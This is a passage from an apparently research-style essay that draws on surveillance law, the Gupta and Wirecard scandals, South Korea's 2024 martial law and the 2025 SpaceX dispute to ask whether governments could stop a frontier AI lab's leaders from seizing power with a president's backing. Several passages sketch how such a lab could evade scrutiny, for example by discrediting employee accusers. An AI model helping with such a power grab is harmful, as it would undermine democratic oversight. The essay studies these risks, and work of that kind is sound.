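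That letter dates from a crisis in March 2004. Attorney General John Ashcroft was in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to approve part of the programme. White House officials went to Ashcroft's bedside to get his signature, but he also refused. Bush renewed the programme with the White House counsel's signature instead, then agreed to change it when Comey, FBI Director Robert Mueller and others prepared to resign. In the meantime, the companies relied on an assurance that Ashcroft and Comey had refused to give.

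In May 2006 USA Today reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had given the NSA the call records of tens of millions of Americans, and that Qwest, a large company serving 14 mostly western states, had refused. Verizon and BellSouth disputed the report, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm that either had a contract to supply the records. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive at the time of the request, said Nacchio asked whether the NSA had a warrant and refused when he learned that it had none and did not want to seek one. According to USA Today, the agency had suggested that Qwest could lose classified contracts if it refused.

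Nacchio later claimed that the NSA had carried out a threat of this kind. In April 2007 a jury convicted him of insider trading for selling about $52 million of shares in early 2001 while he knew that Qwest might miss its revenue targets. In court papers he argued that he had been optimistic because he expected secret government contracts, and that the NSA had dropped Qwest from one of them after he refused a request at a meeting on 27 February 2001. The jury did not hear this, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2009.

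The meeting took place more than six months before the September attacks, so Nacchio cannot have been punished there for refusing the programme that Bush authorized in October. He also had a strong motive to blame the government. Losing a contract would be a plausible penalty from an agency that was also a customer, but the public evidence that this happened is mostly Nacchio's own account.

### The lawsuits and the immunity law

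The New York Times revealed the warrantless programme on 16 December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the administration's request. Bush confirmed the next day that he had authorized the interception of some international communications.

In January 2006 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued AT&T on behalf of its customers in *Hepting v. AT&T*. Its best evidence came from Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician who had worked in a San Francisco building where the company had fitted splitters to its fibre-optic cables. The splitters divided the light in the cables, sending a copy of everything the cables carried to a locked room. Klein said only a technician cleared by the NSA could enter it. He had company documents showing the wiring but could not show what happened to the data inside the room.

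The government asked the judge, Vaughn Walker, to dismiss the case under the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. Walker refused in July 2006. He thought AT&T's cooperation was hardly a secret after the government's own statements, and that no reasonable company could have believed the alleged mass surveillance was legal. The government and AT&T appealed. Walker was also assigned similar suits against other companies, bringing the total to about forty.

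Before the appeals court ruled, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act of 2008. Although Democrats controlled both chambers, the bill passed 293 to 129 in the House and 69 to 28 in the Senate. The Senate voted 66 to 32 against an amendment to remove the immunity.

Under the Act, a judge had to dismiss a suit promptly if the Attorney General certified any one of the following:

1. The surveillance court had ordered the company to help.
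2. The company held a written certification of a kind that older law already accepted.
3. The government had issued a formal directive to the company under FISA.
4. The president had authorized the help between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007 in order to detect or prevent a terrorist attack, and the company had a written request saying that he had authorized it and that it had been "determined to be lawful".
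5. The company had not given the help at all.

Congress wrote the fourth ground for Bush's programme. It did not require the Attorney General to have determined that the programme was lawful, so a letter citing the White House counsel's determination would be enough, even if that determination was wrong. A judge could look at the letters in private, but could reject the certification only if it lacked "substantial evidence", a lenient test. If the Attorney General said that disclosure would harm national security, the judge could not reveal which ground applied, so customers could not tell from a dismissal whether their company had helped the NSA.

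Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed his certification in September 2008, and Walker dismissed the suits against the companies in June 2009. The customers argued on appeal that Congress had unconstitutionally let the Attorney General decide whether the law applied to their cases. The appeals court rejected this argument in December 2011, noting that the customers could still sue the government, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2012. The main suit against the government, *Jewel v. NSA*, ended in 2022 without a ruling on whether the surveillance had been legal.

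The Senate intelligence committee had given two reasons for immunity. The first was that it was fair, because the companies had relied on letters of assurance in an emergency and government secrecy kept them from using those letters in their defence. That is a good reason to stop customers from collecting damages from the companies, but it does not explain why nobody should have had to answer for the programme. The Senate also rejected a proposal to make the government the defendant in the companies' place.

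The second reason for ending the lawsuits was that companies might otherwise refuse to cooperate in future, and the committee called the possible loss of intelligence "simply unacceptable". Officials were citing their dependence on the companies as grounds for shielding them, which is what we would expect if dependence protects suppliers.

### PRISM and Yahoo's refusal

The FISA Amendments Act also added section 702 to FISA. This section allows agencies to target foreigners believed to be abroad without a court order for each one. The surveillance court approves the general procedures once a year, and the government can then send directives that compel American companies to help.

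In June 2013 the Guardian and the Washington Post published NSA slides that Snowden had leaked about a programme called PRISM. The slides listed nine services, from Microsoft, which joined in 2007, to Apple, which joined in 2012, and described collection "directly from the servers" of the companies. The companies replied that they had never heard of PRISM, gave no agency direct access to their servers, and handed over data only when the law required it.

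In a 2014 report, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, supported the companies on the main point. It explained that the government sends identifiers, such as email addresses, to a company, which must hand over the communications of those accounts. Under a separate method, called upstream collection, telecommunications companies help the NSA search traffic crossing the internet's main cables.

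Yahoo fought an early version of this system. In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary forerunner of section 702. The government began sending Yahoo demands that November, according to Talking Biz News, and the company objected that they were unconstitutional and too broad. The Justice Department asked the surveillance court to fine Yahoo at least $250,000 a day. The judge threatened a fine but was less specific about the amount, and Yahoo complied in May 2008.

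Yahoo lost its appeal too. The review court ruled on 22 August 2008 and published a redacted opinion the following January, notes ODNI (2014), the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. The public version did not name Yahoo, but the government received permission to show other companies documents from the case, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. The Intercept (2014) reports, citing the Washington Post, that officials used the ruling to press other companies to comply. In 1945, the army had similarly used Western Union's consent to press ITT, though without a court ruling.

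Qwest could refuse to join the Bush administration's warrantless surveillance programme because the NSA had no legal order to enforce. Yahoo could challenge its orders in court, but after it lost, it had to comply or pay fines. Legal compulsion also made companies less complicit, because their lawyers no longer had to decide whether a letter from the White House was sufficient legal authority.

The NSA did not always rely on orders. In October 2013 the Washington Post reported from other Snowden documents that the NSA and its British counterpart were copying data as it passed between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad, apparently without the companies' knowledge. Both companies were already supplying data under PRISM. Google was angry, and both companies moved to encrypt the links between their data centres.

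### Section 702 after its expiry

Section 702 always had an expiry date, and Congress renewed it each time until 2026. In April it passed two short extensions. The House also voted for a three-year renewal, but on 5 June the Senate refused by 52 votes to 47 to take it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Many members wanted to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages collected under the programme. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes a collapse in Democratic support after President Donald Trump made a political ally, the housing official Bill Pulte, acting Director of National Intelligence.

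Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continued. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing authorizations and directives run until their own expiry dates. The surveillance court reportedly approved the collection for a year in March, and Sledge gives the end date as 17 March 2027. Until then, companies must still obey directives and are still protected from lawsuits. They can challenge a directive in the surveillance court, and the government can ask the same court to compel them. In 2008 the court held that directives under the Protect America Act remained enforceable after that law had lapsed.

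Officials nevertheless worry that the companies will stop cooperating. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Some lawmakers fear that companies will sue and stop supplying data while the courts decide, although advocates on all sides expect such suits to fail. In November Jay Clayton, by then Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection, but he still wanted the law renewed so that companies would not refuse to comply.

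By early December Congress had not restored Section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) describes a letter in which Clayton, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked for its renewal, and an unsettled argument over attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill. If Congress does nothing, then after March the government will generally need a court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

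In June Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairs of the intelligence and judiciary committees, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to prepare, if necessary, an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. The Congressional Research Service quotes their letter but does not say what legal force such an order would have. An order could put companies back in something like their position in 2001, with a president's authorization but no new directive under section 702.

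### Did the agencies become the companies' partners?

In SHAMROCK and the surveillance programme of 2001 to 2007, the government was supposed to enforce the laws on private communications, but it asked companies to do things that the companies' own lawyers, or a federal judge, thought illegal. The people who wanted the data then gave executives assurances. Once the programmes came to light, presidents invoked secrecy, and in 2008 Congress ended the lawsuits that might have produced a ruling.

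In the earlier rule, C was the harm to an agency from losing its supplier. But an agency that has asked a company to break the law will also expose itself by taking any action against that company. The Justice Department could hardly have prosecuted AT&T without putting Bush's authorization on trial, and switching to another supplier would not have removed that exposure.

Defenders of the programmes can answer that the system worked, though slowly. The Justice Department forced changes in 2004, and in January 2007 the administration put the surveillance under the secret court's supervision. Congress debated the matter twice and passed a law by large majorities. Judges then enforced some of its limits. In 2011 the court found that upstream collection was capturing tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, ruled the NSA's handling of them unconstitutional, and made the agency change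 its procedures. Congress made 56 changes to section 702 in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026). In 2026 it let the law expire, which suggests that legislators do not always protect these arrangements.

I find this persuasive for the period after 2008, though I have reservations about how well the court can supervise what it does not see. Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* recounts a 2022 surveillance court opinion that counted more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of the collected data. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a hostile commentary that draws on press reports, says that a ruling the government had not released by 2026 faulted agencies for using filtering tools to examine Americans' messages without recording the searches.

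The defence is weaker for the years before 2007. Congress could have legalized future surveillance without dismissing the lawsuits over past surveillance. Serious review also began only after the newspaper reports. Before that, a few members of Congress and the surveillance court's presiding judge had been told about Bush's programme in secret, but the rest of the court had not.

The companies in these cases did what the state wanted, and the agencies had no apparent reason to fear AT&T, so the cases are weak evidence about whether the NSA would act against a company that was plotting against the state. Frontier labs may also be less willing to help than the telephone companies were. Anthropic, for example, refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans.

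The cases are more relevant to a power grab in which a president and a lab's leaders act together. In 2004 the companies accepted a letter from the White House counsel saying that a secret programme was lawful, apparently without knowing that the Justice Department disagreed. A lab's staff could receive a similar letter. Bush gave way because senior officials were prepared to resign, which they could threaten only because they had been told about the programme.

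## When elected leaders back the company: the Gupta family in South Africa, Wirecard in Germany, and the legal position in the United States

In 2004 senior American officials changed a secret surveillance programme by preparing to resign over it. In South Africa in 2011, three intelligence chiefs objected in private when the government stopped their inquiry into the Guptas, a business family close to President Jacob Zuma, and all three soon left their posts. In Germany, ministers and the financial regulator sided with the payments company Wirecard against its critics until it collapsed in 2020, although there is no known order to leave the company alone.

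The Gupta family's companies and Wirecard had political favour. Dependence explains little in either case, because South African intelligence did not need the Guptas' products and Germany had other payments companies.

### The inquiry into the Guptas

Ajay, Atul and Rajesh Gupta moved from India to South Africa in the 1990s and built a business in computers, mining and media. President Jacob Zuma's son Duduzane was their business partner. The State Security Agency, which handled civilian intelligence at home and abroad, had reasons to investigate the family. The Guptas had told a politician that he was about to become sports minister before Zuma told him, according to a summary of the Zondo Commission's findings by the Financial and Fiscal Commission (2022), a state advisory body. The Zondo Commission was the judicial inquiry into corruption under Zuma. American officials had also asked about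 the family's part in a uranium mining deal (Mahlati, 2019, *Cwele, Zuma were against probe into Guptas, Zondo Commission hears*).

Gibson Njenje, the head of domestic intelligence, saw the family's influence himself in 2011, at a meeting between the mining minister and Ajay Gupta. A senior official had asked him to attend, hoping his presence would reduce Gupta's bullying. Gupta held the meeting in the president's study at Zuma's official residence, without Zuma. Daily Maverick's *Guptas' extraordinary bullying tactics revealed at Zondo commission* reports Njenje's testimony that Gupta talked down to the minister and kept pressing her for mineral rights. The intelligence chiefs wondered whether the Gupta brothers worked for the Indian government.

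Njenje wanted to investigate together with Mo Shaik, the head of foreign intelligence, and Jeff Maqetuka, the agency's director-general. Their minister, Siyabonga Cwele, told them to stop because he thought investigating the Guptas would amount to investigating Zuma. According to Daily Maverick's *According to Zondo*, they replied that they were trying to help the president deal with the family.

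They then put their case to Zuma, who defended his friendship with the Guptas. Daily Maverick's *Investigate Arthur Fraser, David Mahlobo and Thulani Dlomo* reports that the commission accepted he might not have given an express instruction, but found that he "said enough" for the three to understand that he did not want an investigation. Njenje told the commission, "we were being blocked from doing our work".

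Zuma preferred intelligence from Richard Mdluli, the head of police crime intelligence, who had supplied a report alleging a plot to remove him. The three chiefs, with decades of experience between them, dismissed the report, but Zuma believed Mdluli. TimesLIVE's *SSA and crime intelligence 'peddled fake intelligence reports for Zuma and allies'* (2022) quotes the commission's view that he did so to show his lack of confidence in the chiefs when they raised the Guptas. A president with several agencies can choose the one that tells him what he wants to hear. Mdluli, who needed the president's help after his arrest in 2011 on charges that included kidnapping, wrote to Zuma offering to help him win the next party leadership election.

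Another stand-down order that year was explicit. Njenje's team had investigated a covert network run by Arthur Fraser, a former deputy head of the agency, which had spent about 600 million rand, partly on houses, cars and jobs for relatives. Prosecutors already had the evidence when Cwele summoned Njenje to Johannesburg's airport and told him the case had to stop. Cwele said the decision was Zuma's and that a prosecution would endanger national security. The commission accepted that Cwele had said this, according to the Mail & Guardian. Zuma made Fraser head of the agency in 2016. Years later Fraser, by then in charge of the prisons, released Zuma on medical parole against the parole board's recommendation.

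### What happened to the three chiefs

Njenje had resigned by October 2011, after turning down a post as an ambassador. Cwele told parliament that the resignation was "not linked to any political interference", according to the South African Government's *Response by Minister of State Security to Parliamentary Question 3785*. SAnews' *Shaik, Magetuka not leaving State Security Ministry* (2011) reports that Cwele also dismissed as rumours the claims that Shaik and Maqetuka were leaving. Within weeks Maqetuka announced he would retire in January, when he turned 60, instead of serving out his contract to the following October. In his message to staff, quoted by the Mail & Guardian, he said he had raised concerns about the state of the agency with Zuma and Cwele.

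Cwele offered Shaik the embassy in Japan, which had just had an earthquake and a nuclear accident. The next offer was Canada. Shaik had mentioned Canada only to Zuma, so he concluded that Zuma himself wanted him out. He declined and resigned in 2012. By August he was running a new subsidiary of the state-owned Development Bank of Southern Africa (IOL, *Moe Shaik going full tilt in DBSA job*, 2012).

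The government made these offers quietly, and to outsiders it would have looked like a few senior officials were leaving in mid-career. The chiefs testified publicly about the Guptas years later, at the commission.

### Would the inquiry have worked?

The commission's final report, published in June 2022, said that the commission itself "may not in fact have been necessary" if the agency had detected and countered state capture when the symptoms first appeared. The Financial and Fiscal Commission wrote more cautiously in its summary that a timely investigation could have prevented at least some of the Guptas' activities and the loss of billions of rand.

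The cautious version is easier to believe, because the agency's report would have gone to Cwele and Zuma, who did not want it. Fraser's case had reached the prosecutors, much further than the Gupta inquiry ever got, and the government stopped it anyway. For the Gupta inquiry to do better, the three chiefs would have needed someone else to report to.

The oversight bodies that should have filled this role were weak. For years, Parliament's intelligence committee did nothing about Zuma's unlawful proclamation merging the domestic and foreign services. The post of Inspector-General of Intelligence, the agency's watchdog, was vacant for 22 months and was funded from the agency's budget. When a later inspector-general told Fraser that he was under investigation, Fraser revoked the inspector-general's security clearance. Staff of the merged agency also had to swear allegiance to Zuma personally,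 rather than to the Constitution as they had before.

Zuma's opponents made progress through institutions he could not control. In 2016 the Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, an ombudsman whom only parliament can vote to remove, published a report on the Guptas and called for a judicial inquiry. The next year, journalists obtained a large cache of the family's emails, and a court ordered Zuma to set up the inquiry. He resigned in February 2018, soon after setting it up. By then the Guptas had benefited from almost seven more years of his presidency.

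Cwele's side of the argument has some merit, even if he made it for bad reasons. Ministers control intelligence services partly so that spies do not investigate politicians as they please. Mdluli, an intelligence chief, falsely accused people of plotting against the state. A rule that let any intelligence chief pursue the president's friends on his own authority would have protected Mdluli as well as Njenje. The commission recommended keeping ministers out of operations, which would have removed Cwele's power to stop the inquiry. Somebody independent would still have had to check the inquiry's evidence.

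### Wirecard

Wirecard, based near Munich, processed card payments. In 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's thirty largest listed companies, and politicians welcomed a German technology company that could compete abroad. In January 2019 the Financial Times reported a whistleblower's allegations of forged contracts at Wirecard's Singapore office, and the company's share price fell.

Wirecard claimed that short sellers were working with journalists to push its share price down. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. The Munich prosecutors took the claim seriously and passed it on to BaFin, the federal financial regulator. On 18 February BaFin banned new short sales of Wirecard shares for two months, its first such ban for a single company. Elisabeth Roegele, the executive director responsible, had worked on the ban for only three days, according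 to a note on the parliamentary hearings by the shareholders' association SdK (2021). In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists for suspected market manipulation. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

That September, Chancellor Angela Merkel met a former economy minister who was lobbying for Wirecard, then promoted the company's expansion plans on a visit to China. The finance ministry had given her office selective information beforehand, according to BusinessLIVE's *Merkel unaware of Wirecard allegations when lobbying China* (2021). Merkel testified in April 2021 that she had not known of serious wrongdoing at the time.

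In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency. Lawmakers estimated the total damage at more than €20 billion. Jan Marsalek, who had run the company's operations, fled. At a London trial that ended in 2025, prosecutors said he had directed a ring of spies for Russia. German officials had spent 2019 looking for a conspiracy against Wirecard while Marsalek was apparently working with Russian intelligence.

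### What the Bundestag found

The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, opened an inquiry in October 2020, heard from about 100 witnesses and published its report in June 2021. The lawmakers found a "collective oversight failure" involving BaFin, prosecutors and lobbyists, among others (Euronews, 2021). They concluded that the finance ministry had looked for reasons not to investigate Wirecard, and that officials had investigated the company's critics instead of its executives. They called Merkel "too naive" in her dealings with the lobbyist.

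The finance minister was Olaf Scholz, a Social Democrat who was then running to succeed Merkel. One lawmaker, quoted by The Independent, accused him of "implausible lapses of memory" and argued that his ministry should have stepped in over the ban on short selling. The parties disagreed about how much blame he deserved. The opposition FDP, Linke and Grüne wrote a joint dissent, *Sondervotum* (2021), while Scholz's own party defended him. An election was three months away, so each party had a motive for its reading of the evidence. The heads of BaFin lost their jobs, but Scholz won the election.

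The inquiry did not settle who should have stopped Wirecard. Landgraf, in *Finanzpolitischer Patriotismus*, an article in a left-wing German weekly, says the biggest puzzle is still how the company escaped for years despite so many warnings. He puts most of the blame on the link between BaFin and the Munich prosecutors. Each treated the other's involvement as a sign that Wirecard's own story was credible.

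Political influence could have worked without an order, because BaFin was not independent of the ministry and could guess what the minister would like. A ministry official told the inquiry that the ministry had legal and technical supervision of BaFin (transcript in Bundestag, 2021). ESMA, Europe's securities regulator, had approved the ban on short selling in 2019, but its November 2020 review of the affair found a heightened risk that the ministry could influence BaFin, which reported to the ministry often and in detail, sometimes before acting.

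In terms of the five steps, the South African chiefs noticed and judged correctly, but Zuma and Cwele stopped them at the decision. BaFin failed earlier, in judging what the signs meant. Its p, the probability it gave to a fraud by Wirecard, was low because it had decided that the accusers were the criminals. The leaders of an AI lab could try the same defence by telling the government that the employees accusing them were working for a rival or for China, and a government proud of the lab might want to believe it.

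### Who can stop an inquiry in the United States

An American president can lawfully stop most federal investigations. The FBI is part of the Justice Department and answers to the Attorney General. The president can dismiss the Attorney General or the FBI director at any time, even though the director has a ten-year term. Since the Watergate scandal of the 1970s, administrations have had policies limiting what the White House may say to prosecutors about particular cases, but presidents write these policies and can ignore them. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that decisions about whom to investigate and prosecute belong exclusively to the executive branch, and that a president cannot be prosecuted for discussing them with Justice Department officials.

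The intelligence agencies are no more independent, because the president can dismiss their heads at will. The law that created the CIA denies it police powers and any internal security role, so investigating a plot by American executives would fall to the FBI unless there were signs of foreign involvement.

A president who backed a lab would not need to order the armed forces to stand down, because they could not lawfully move against it on their own initiative. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 forbids soldiers to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress authorizes it. The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president decide whether to send troops against a rebellion.

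Congress had given some agencies more protection. Since 1914 the law had allowed presidents to remove commissioners of the FTC, the antitrust agency that reported on the oil companies in 1951, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed both of its Democratic commissioners without giving any of these reasons. The ABA Journal describes the dismissals as part of a wider campaign to replace the leaders of independent agencies with loyalists. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

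She lost on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected her predecessors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution grants "the executive power" to a single president, so anyone who uses part of that power must answer to him, and he must be able to dismiss them at will. The FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. Dozens of other commissions use it too, so the president can probably now dismiss their members at will as well. The three dissenters objected that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the early debates left the question unsettled.

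The majority argues that this is democratic accountability, because officials answer to the president and the president answers to the voters, according to the opinion as quoted by Texas Standard. The argument is serious, since voters cannot dismiss a commissioner. It is weaker if the president is helping a company gain power that neither he nor anyone else can check, because the commissioners would then answer to one of the people they should be investigating.

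On the same day, the court left one agency, the Federal Reserve, partly protected. It voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, whom Trump had tried to dismiss from the Federal Reserve's board, stay while her lawsuit continues. The ruling was narrow, and Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, explains that the administration had not let her argue her case before trying to dismiss her. The Congressional Research Service adds that the court upheld the board's protection from removal because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that the court gave the Federal Reserve and the courts as examples of offices without executive power, but did not mention the agencies that police workplace discrimination or unsafe products.

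Inspectors general work inside departments, where they audit spending, investigate misconduct and report to both the department's head and Congress. An inspector general might notice that a department was ignoring warnings about a supplier. On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including the Defense Department's. A 2022 law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September 2025 a federal judge found that he had broken the law but refused to reinstate the eight who had sued, because he could give notice and dismiss them again.

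The bodies that remain outside a president's command each lack something.

| Body | Why the president cannot simply stop it | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Its members have their own voters, and its committees can demand evidence | Police; it normally relies on the Justice Department to prosecute people who defy it |
| Federal courts | Judges serve for life | They must wait for somebody to bring a case, and the marshals who enforce their orders belong to the Justice Department |
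| State and local prosecutors | They enforce state law, and a president cannot pardon state crimes | Access to federal secrets |
| Governors | They command state police and, normally, the state's National Guard | The president can take the Guard under federal command |
| Federal Reserve | The court upheld its protection from removal | Powers beyond banks and money |

State prosecutors look the most useful in this list. Morgenthau, a local prosecutor, broke the BCCI case even though federal officials had obstructed him. But BCCI had left evidence with its auditors and in New York, while evidence of a plot at a frontier lab might be in classified contracts and on the lab's own computers. A president who favoured the lab could also tell federal agencies not to share what they had.

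### Soldiers and intelligence officers in Seoul

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law. A military decree banned all political activity, including by the National Assembly, the parliament. The constitution lets a majority of the Assembly end martial law, so Yoon needed to stop its members from voting. Police blocked the gates, and special forces landed by helicopter and broke in through windows. Lawmakers climbed the fences while their staff blocked corridors with furniture. Shortly after 1 a.m. the 190 members who had got in voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon gave way about three and a half hours later.

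Several officers later described what they had refused to do. Hong Jang-won, the deputy director of the National Intelligence Service, testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to help the military's counterintelligence command "round up" its targets. The head of that command then read him a list of politicians to track down. Hong said he thought it was crazy, stopped writing the names down and did nothing. His director dismissed him within days and disputed his account. Yoon said the call had been about catching spies.

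Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and bring out the people inside, and that he held his soldiers back. Yoon denied ordering the removal of lawmakers. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command said he received a similar order from his superior. Cho asked his superior to reconsider and told the troops coming to reinforce him to wait on the far side of the Han River. The counterintelligence command sent teams to seize the election commission's computers, but its lawyers objected, and some teams waited near the building without going in.

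These men were describing their own conduct while prosecutors were looking for culprits, so they had reason to make their refusals sound firmer than they were. Kwak did send the helicopters. But the soldiers plainly did not use the force they had, and when the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the citizens who had resisted and the troops and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

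### Why a stand-down order is harder to refuse

Yoon ordered soldiers to act, and soldiers can frustrate that kind of order without openly disobeying it, by walking slowly or waiting outside a building. But an officer who delays after being told to stand down is complying. To disobey, he has to act alone, without authority, and probably with his colleagues watching.

The law also treats an order to commit an obvious crime differently from an order to close a file. American service members must obey lawful orders, and military courts presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. Dragging lawmakers out of parliament is an obvious crime, and South Korean officers knew that courts had convicted two former presidents over a coup and a massacre under martial law in 1979 and 1980. Closing a file is ordinary business. An investigator who obeys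 will rarely face charges, and his superior can offer a decent reason. In the BAE case, the Saudi threat to British lives was such a reason for Wardle. In February 2026, American agencies likewise complied within days when Trump ordered them to stop using Anthropic's models.

The Koreans also had another authority to obey. Once the Assembly had voted, on live television and with crowds outside, soldiers could return to barracks and say they were following the constitution. Njenje had only a private conversation with the president and a call from his minister.

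Officials have nevertheless refused stand-down orders. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon told his Attorney General to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate burglary and its cover-up. The Attorney General and his deputy refused and left office, and the department's third-ranking official dismissed Cox that evening. In February 2025 the Justice Department told Danielle Sassoon, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, to drop a corruption case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams, partly because it was interfering with his help on immigration. She resigned, as did several colleagues, and other lawyers in Washington signed the request to dismiss the case. The judge thought the arrangement looked like a bargain, but he had no power to make the department prosecute. He dismissed the case permanently so that the government could not use the threat of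 reviving it to pressure the mayor.

In both cases the superior found somebody within days who was willing to carry out the order. The refusals therefore did not keep the inquiries open, but they did make the orders public. The outcry forced Nixon to accept a new special prosecutor within two weeks, and he resigned the following August. Sassoon's resignation also caused a scandal, but Adams never stood trial. The public could judge both orders because it already knew about the investigations, whereas in 2011 South Africans had heard only rumours of a quarrel between the intelligence chiefs and their minister.

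## SpaceX and the 2025 threat to cancel its contracts

In June 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel the federal contracts of Elon Musk, who runs the rocket and satellite company SpaceX. Unlike the business family that Zuma protected, SpaceX provided services that the government could not easily replace. Officials reviewed the contracts and, according to press reports, concluded that most were too important to cancel.

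### What the government buys from SpaceX

SpaceX launched 85% of American rockets in 2025, according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Space Force Scrambles as SpaceX Retires Its Major Rocket* (2026). The military relied on SpaceX less than this figure suggests, because most of those rockets carried the company's own Starlink internet satellites. In April 2025 the Space Force, which buys launches for the armed forces and spy agencies, planned to give SpaceX 28 of its 54 most demanding launches over the next five years of orders. It assigned 19 to United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, and seven to Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin. But both rivals were relying on new rockets that had flown very few times.

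NASA depended on SpaceX even more for carrying astronauts, because the company's Crew Dragon was the only American spacecraft in service that could take people to the International Space Station. NASA had hired both Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 so that it would always have a backup, but Boeing's Starliner was not yet ready for regular flights. Russia still flew astronauts on its Soyuz capsules but had sharply cut production.

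The armed forces also used Starlink and Starshield, its version for military customers, for communications. SpaceX was building a network of spy satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs them. Its existing federal contracts were worth about $22 billion, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *White House reviews SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk feud simmers, sources say*.

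### The quarrel, 30 May to 11 June 2025

Musk spent the first months of Trump's second term as an adviser in charge of cutting government spending. On Friday 30 May, Trump gave him a friendly send-off in the Oval Office. The same day, the White House told Jared Isaacman, whom Musk had recommended to run NASA, that it was withdrawing his nomination. The next day, according to *Musk Threatens to Decommission Dragon Amid Feud with Trump*, Musk started publicly attacking Trump's tax and spending bill. By Tuesday he was calling it a "disgusting abomination".

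On Thursday 5 June, during a meeting with the German chancellor, Trump said Musk opposed the bill only because it ended subsidies for electric cars. He then posted that the easiest way to save billions was to terminate Musk's "Governmental Subsidies and Contracts". Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon immediately. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, urged the president to seize SpaceX that night under the Defense Production Act, although Congress had let the act's seizure powers lapse in 1953. Later, a stranger on X advised both men to cool off for a couple of days. Musk called this good advice and said he would not decommission Dragon.

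Trump told reporters on Friday that the government would "take a look at everything". On Saturday Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, asked Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser, what plans he had in case Musk stopped delivering. By 11 June Musk had said he regretted some of his posts.

### The review of the contracts

The government had already begun its review. On 9 June the General Services Administration, which manages federal purchasing, asked the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies to fill in "scorecards" on their SpaceX contracts. *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), citing a Wall Street Journal report, says the scorecards covered each contract's value and whether anyone else could do the work.

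The Journal reported that the review was meant to find waste, and the White House said it covered other large contractors too. But people familiar with the order told Reuters that it was meant to let Trump retaliate quickly if he chose to, and one of them said it was "for political ammunition". The timing and the attention to SpaceX make the Reuters account more convincing, though a general audit could have served both purposes.

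In July the Journal reported that officials had decided they could not eliminate most of the contracts because the contracts were "critical to the Defense Department and NASA", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Aides Found Most SpaceX Contracts Were Vital* (2025). The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump Just Can’t Quit Elon Musk’s SpaceX* reported that only a few faced possible further scrutiny. On 24 July Trump wrote that he did not want to destroy Musk's companies and wanted them to thrive.

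This is what we would expect if dependence protects a supplier, because officials said they held back to avoid losing the product. But the evidence is weaker than in the Bell case, because it comes from unnamed officials and nobody has published the scorecards. Trump might also have dropped the idea because Musk had backed down. The agencies that filled in the scorecards had a reason to defend their own programmes, just as the Defense Department had when it defended AT&T. But their central claim about Dragon was easy to check, since no other American spacecraft was carrying crews.

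### What the quarrel says about a real plot

Nobody had accused SpaceX of an offence that cancelling its contracts would stop, so the cancellations would have prevented almost no harm. Trump would have gained little except revenge and perhaps some savings. Officials could therefore have refused even if losing SpaceX would have done only modest damage to their work. A government might give up its only crew capsule to stop a coup even if it would not do so because the president was angry with the capsule's owner.

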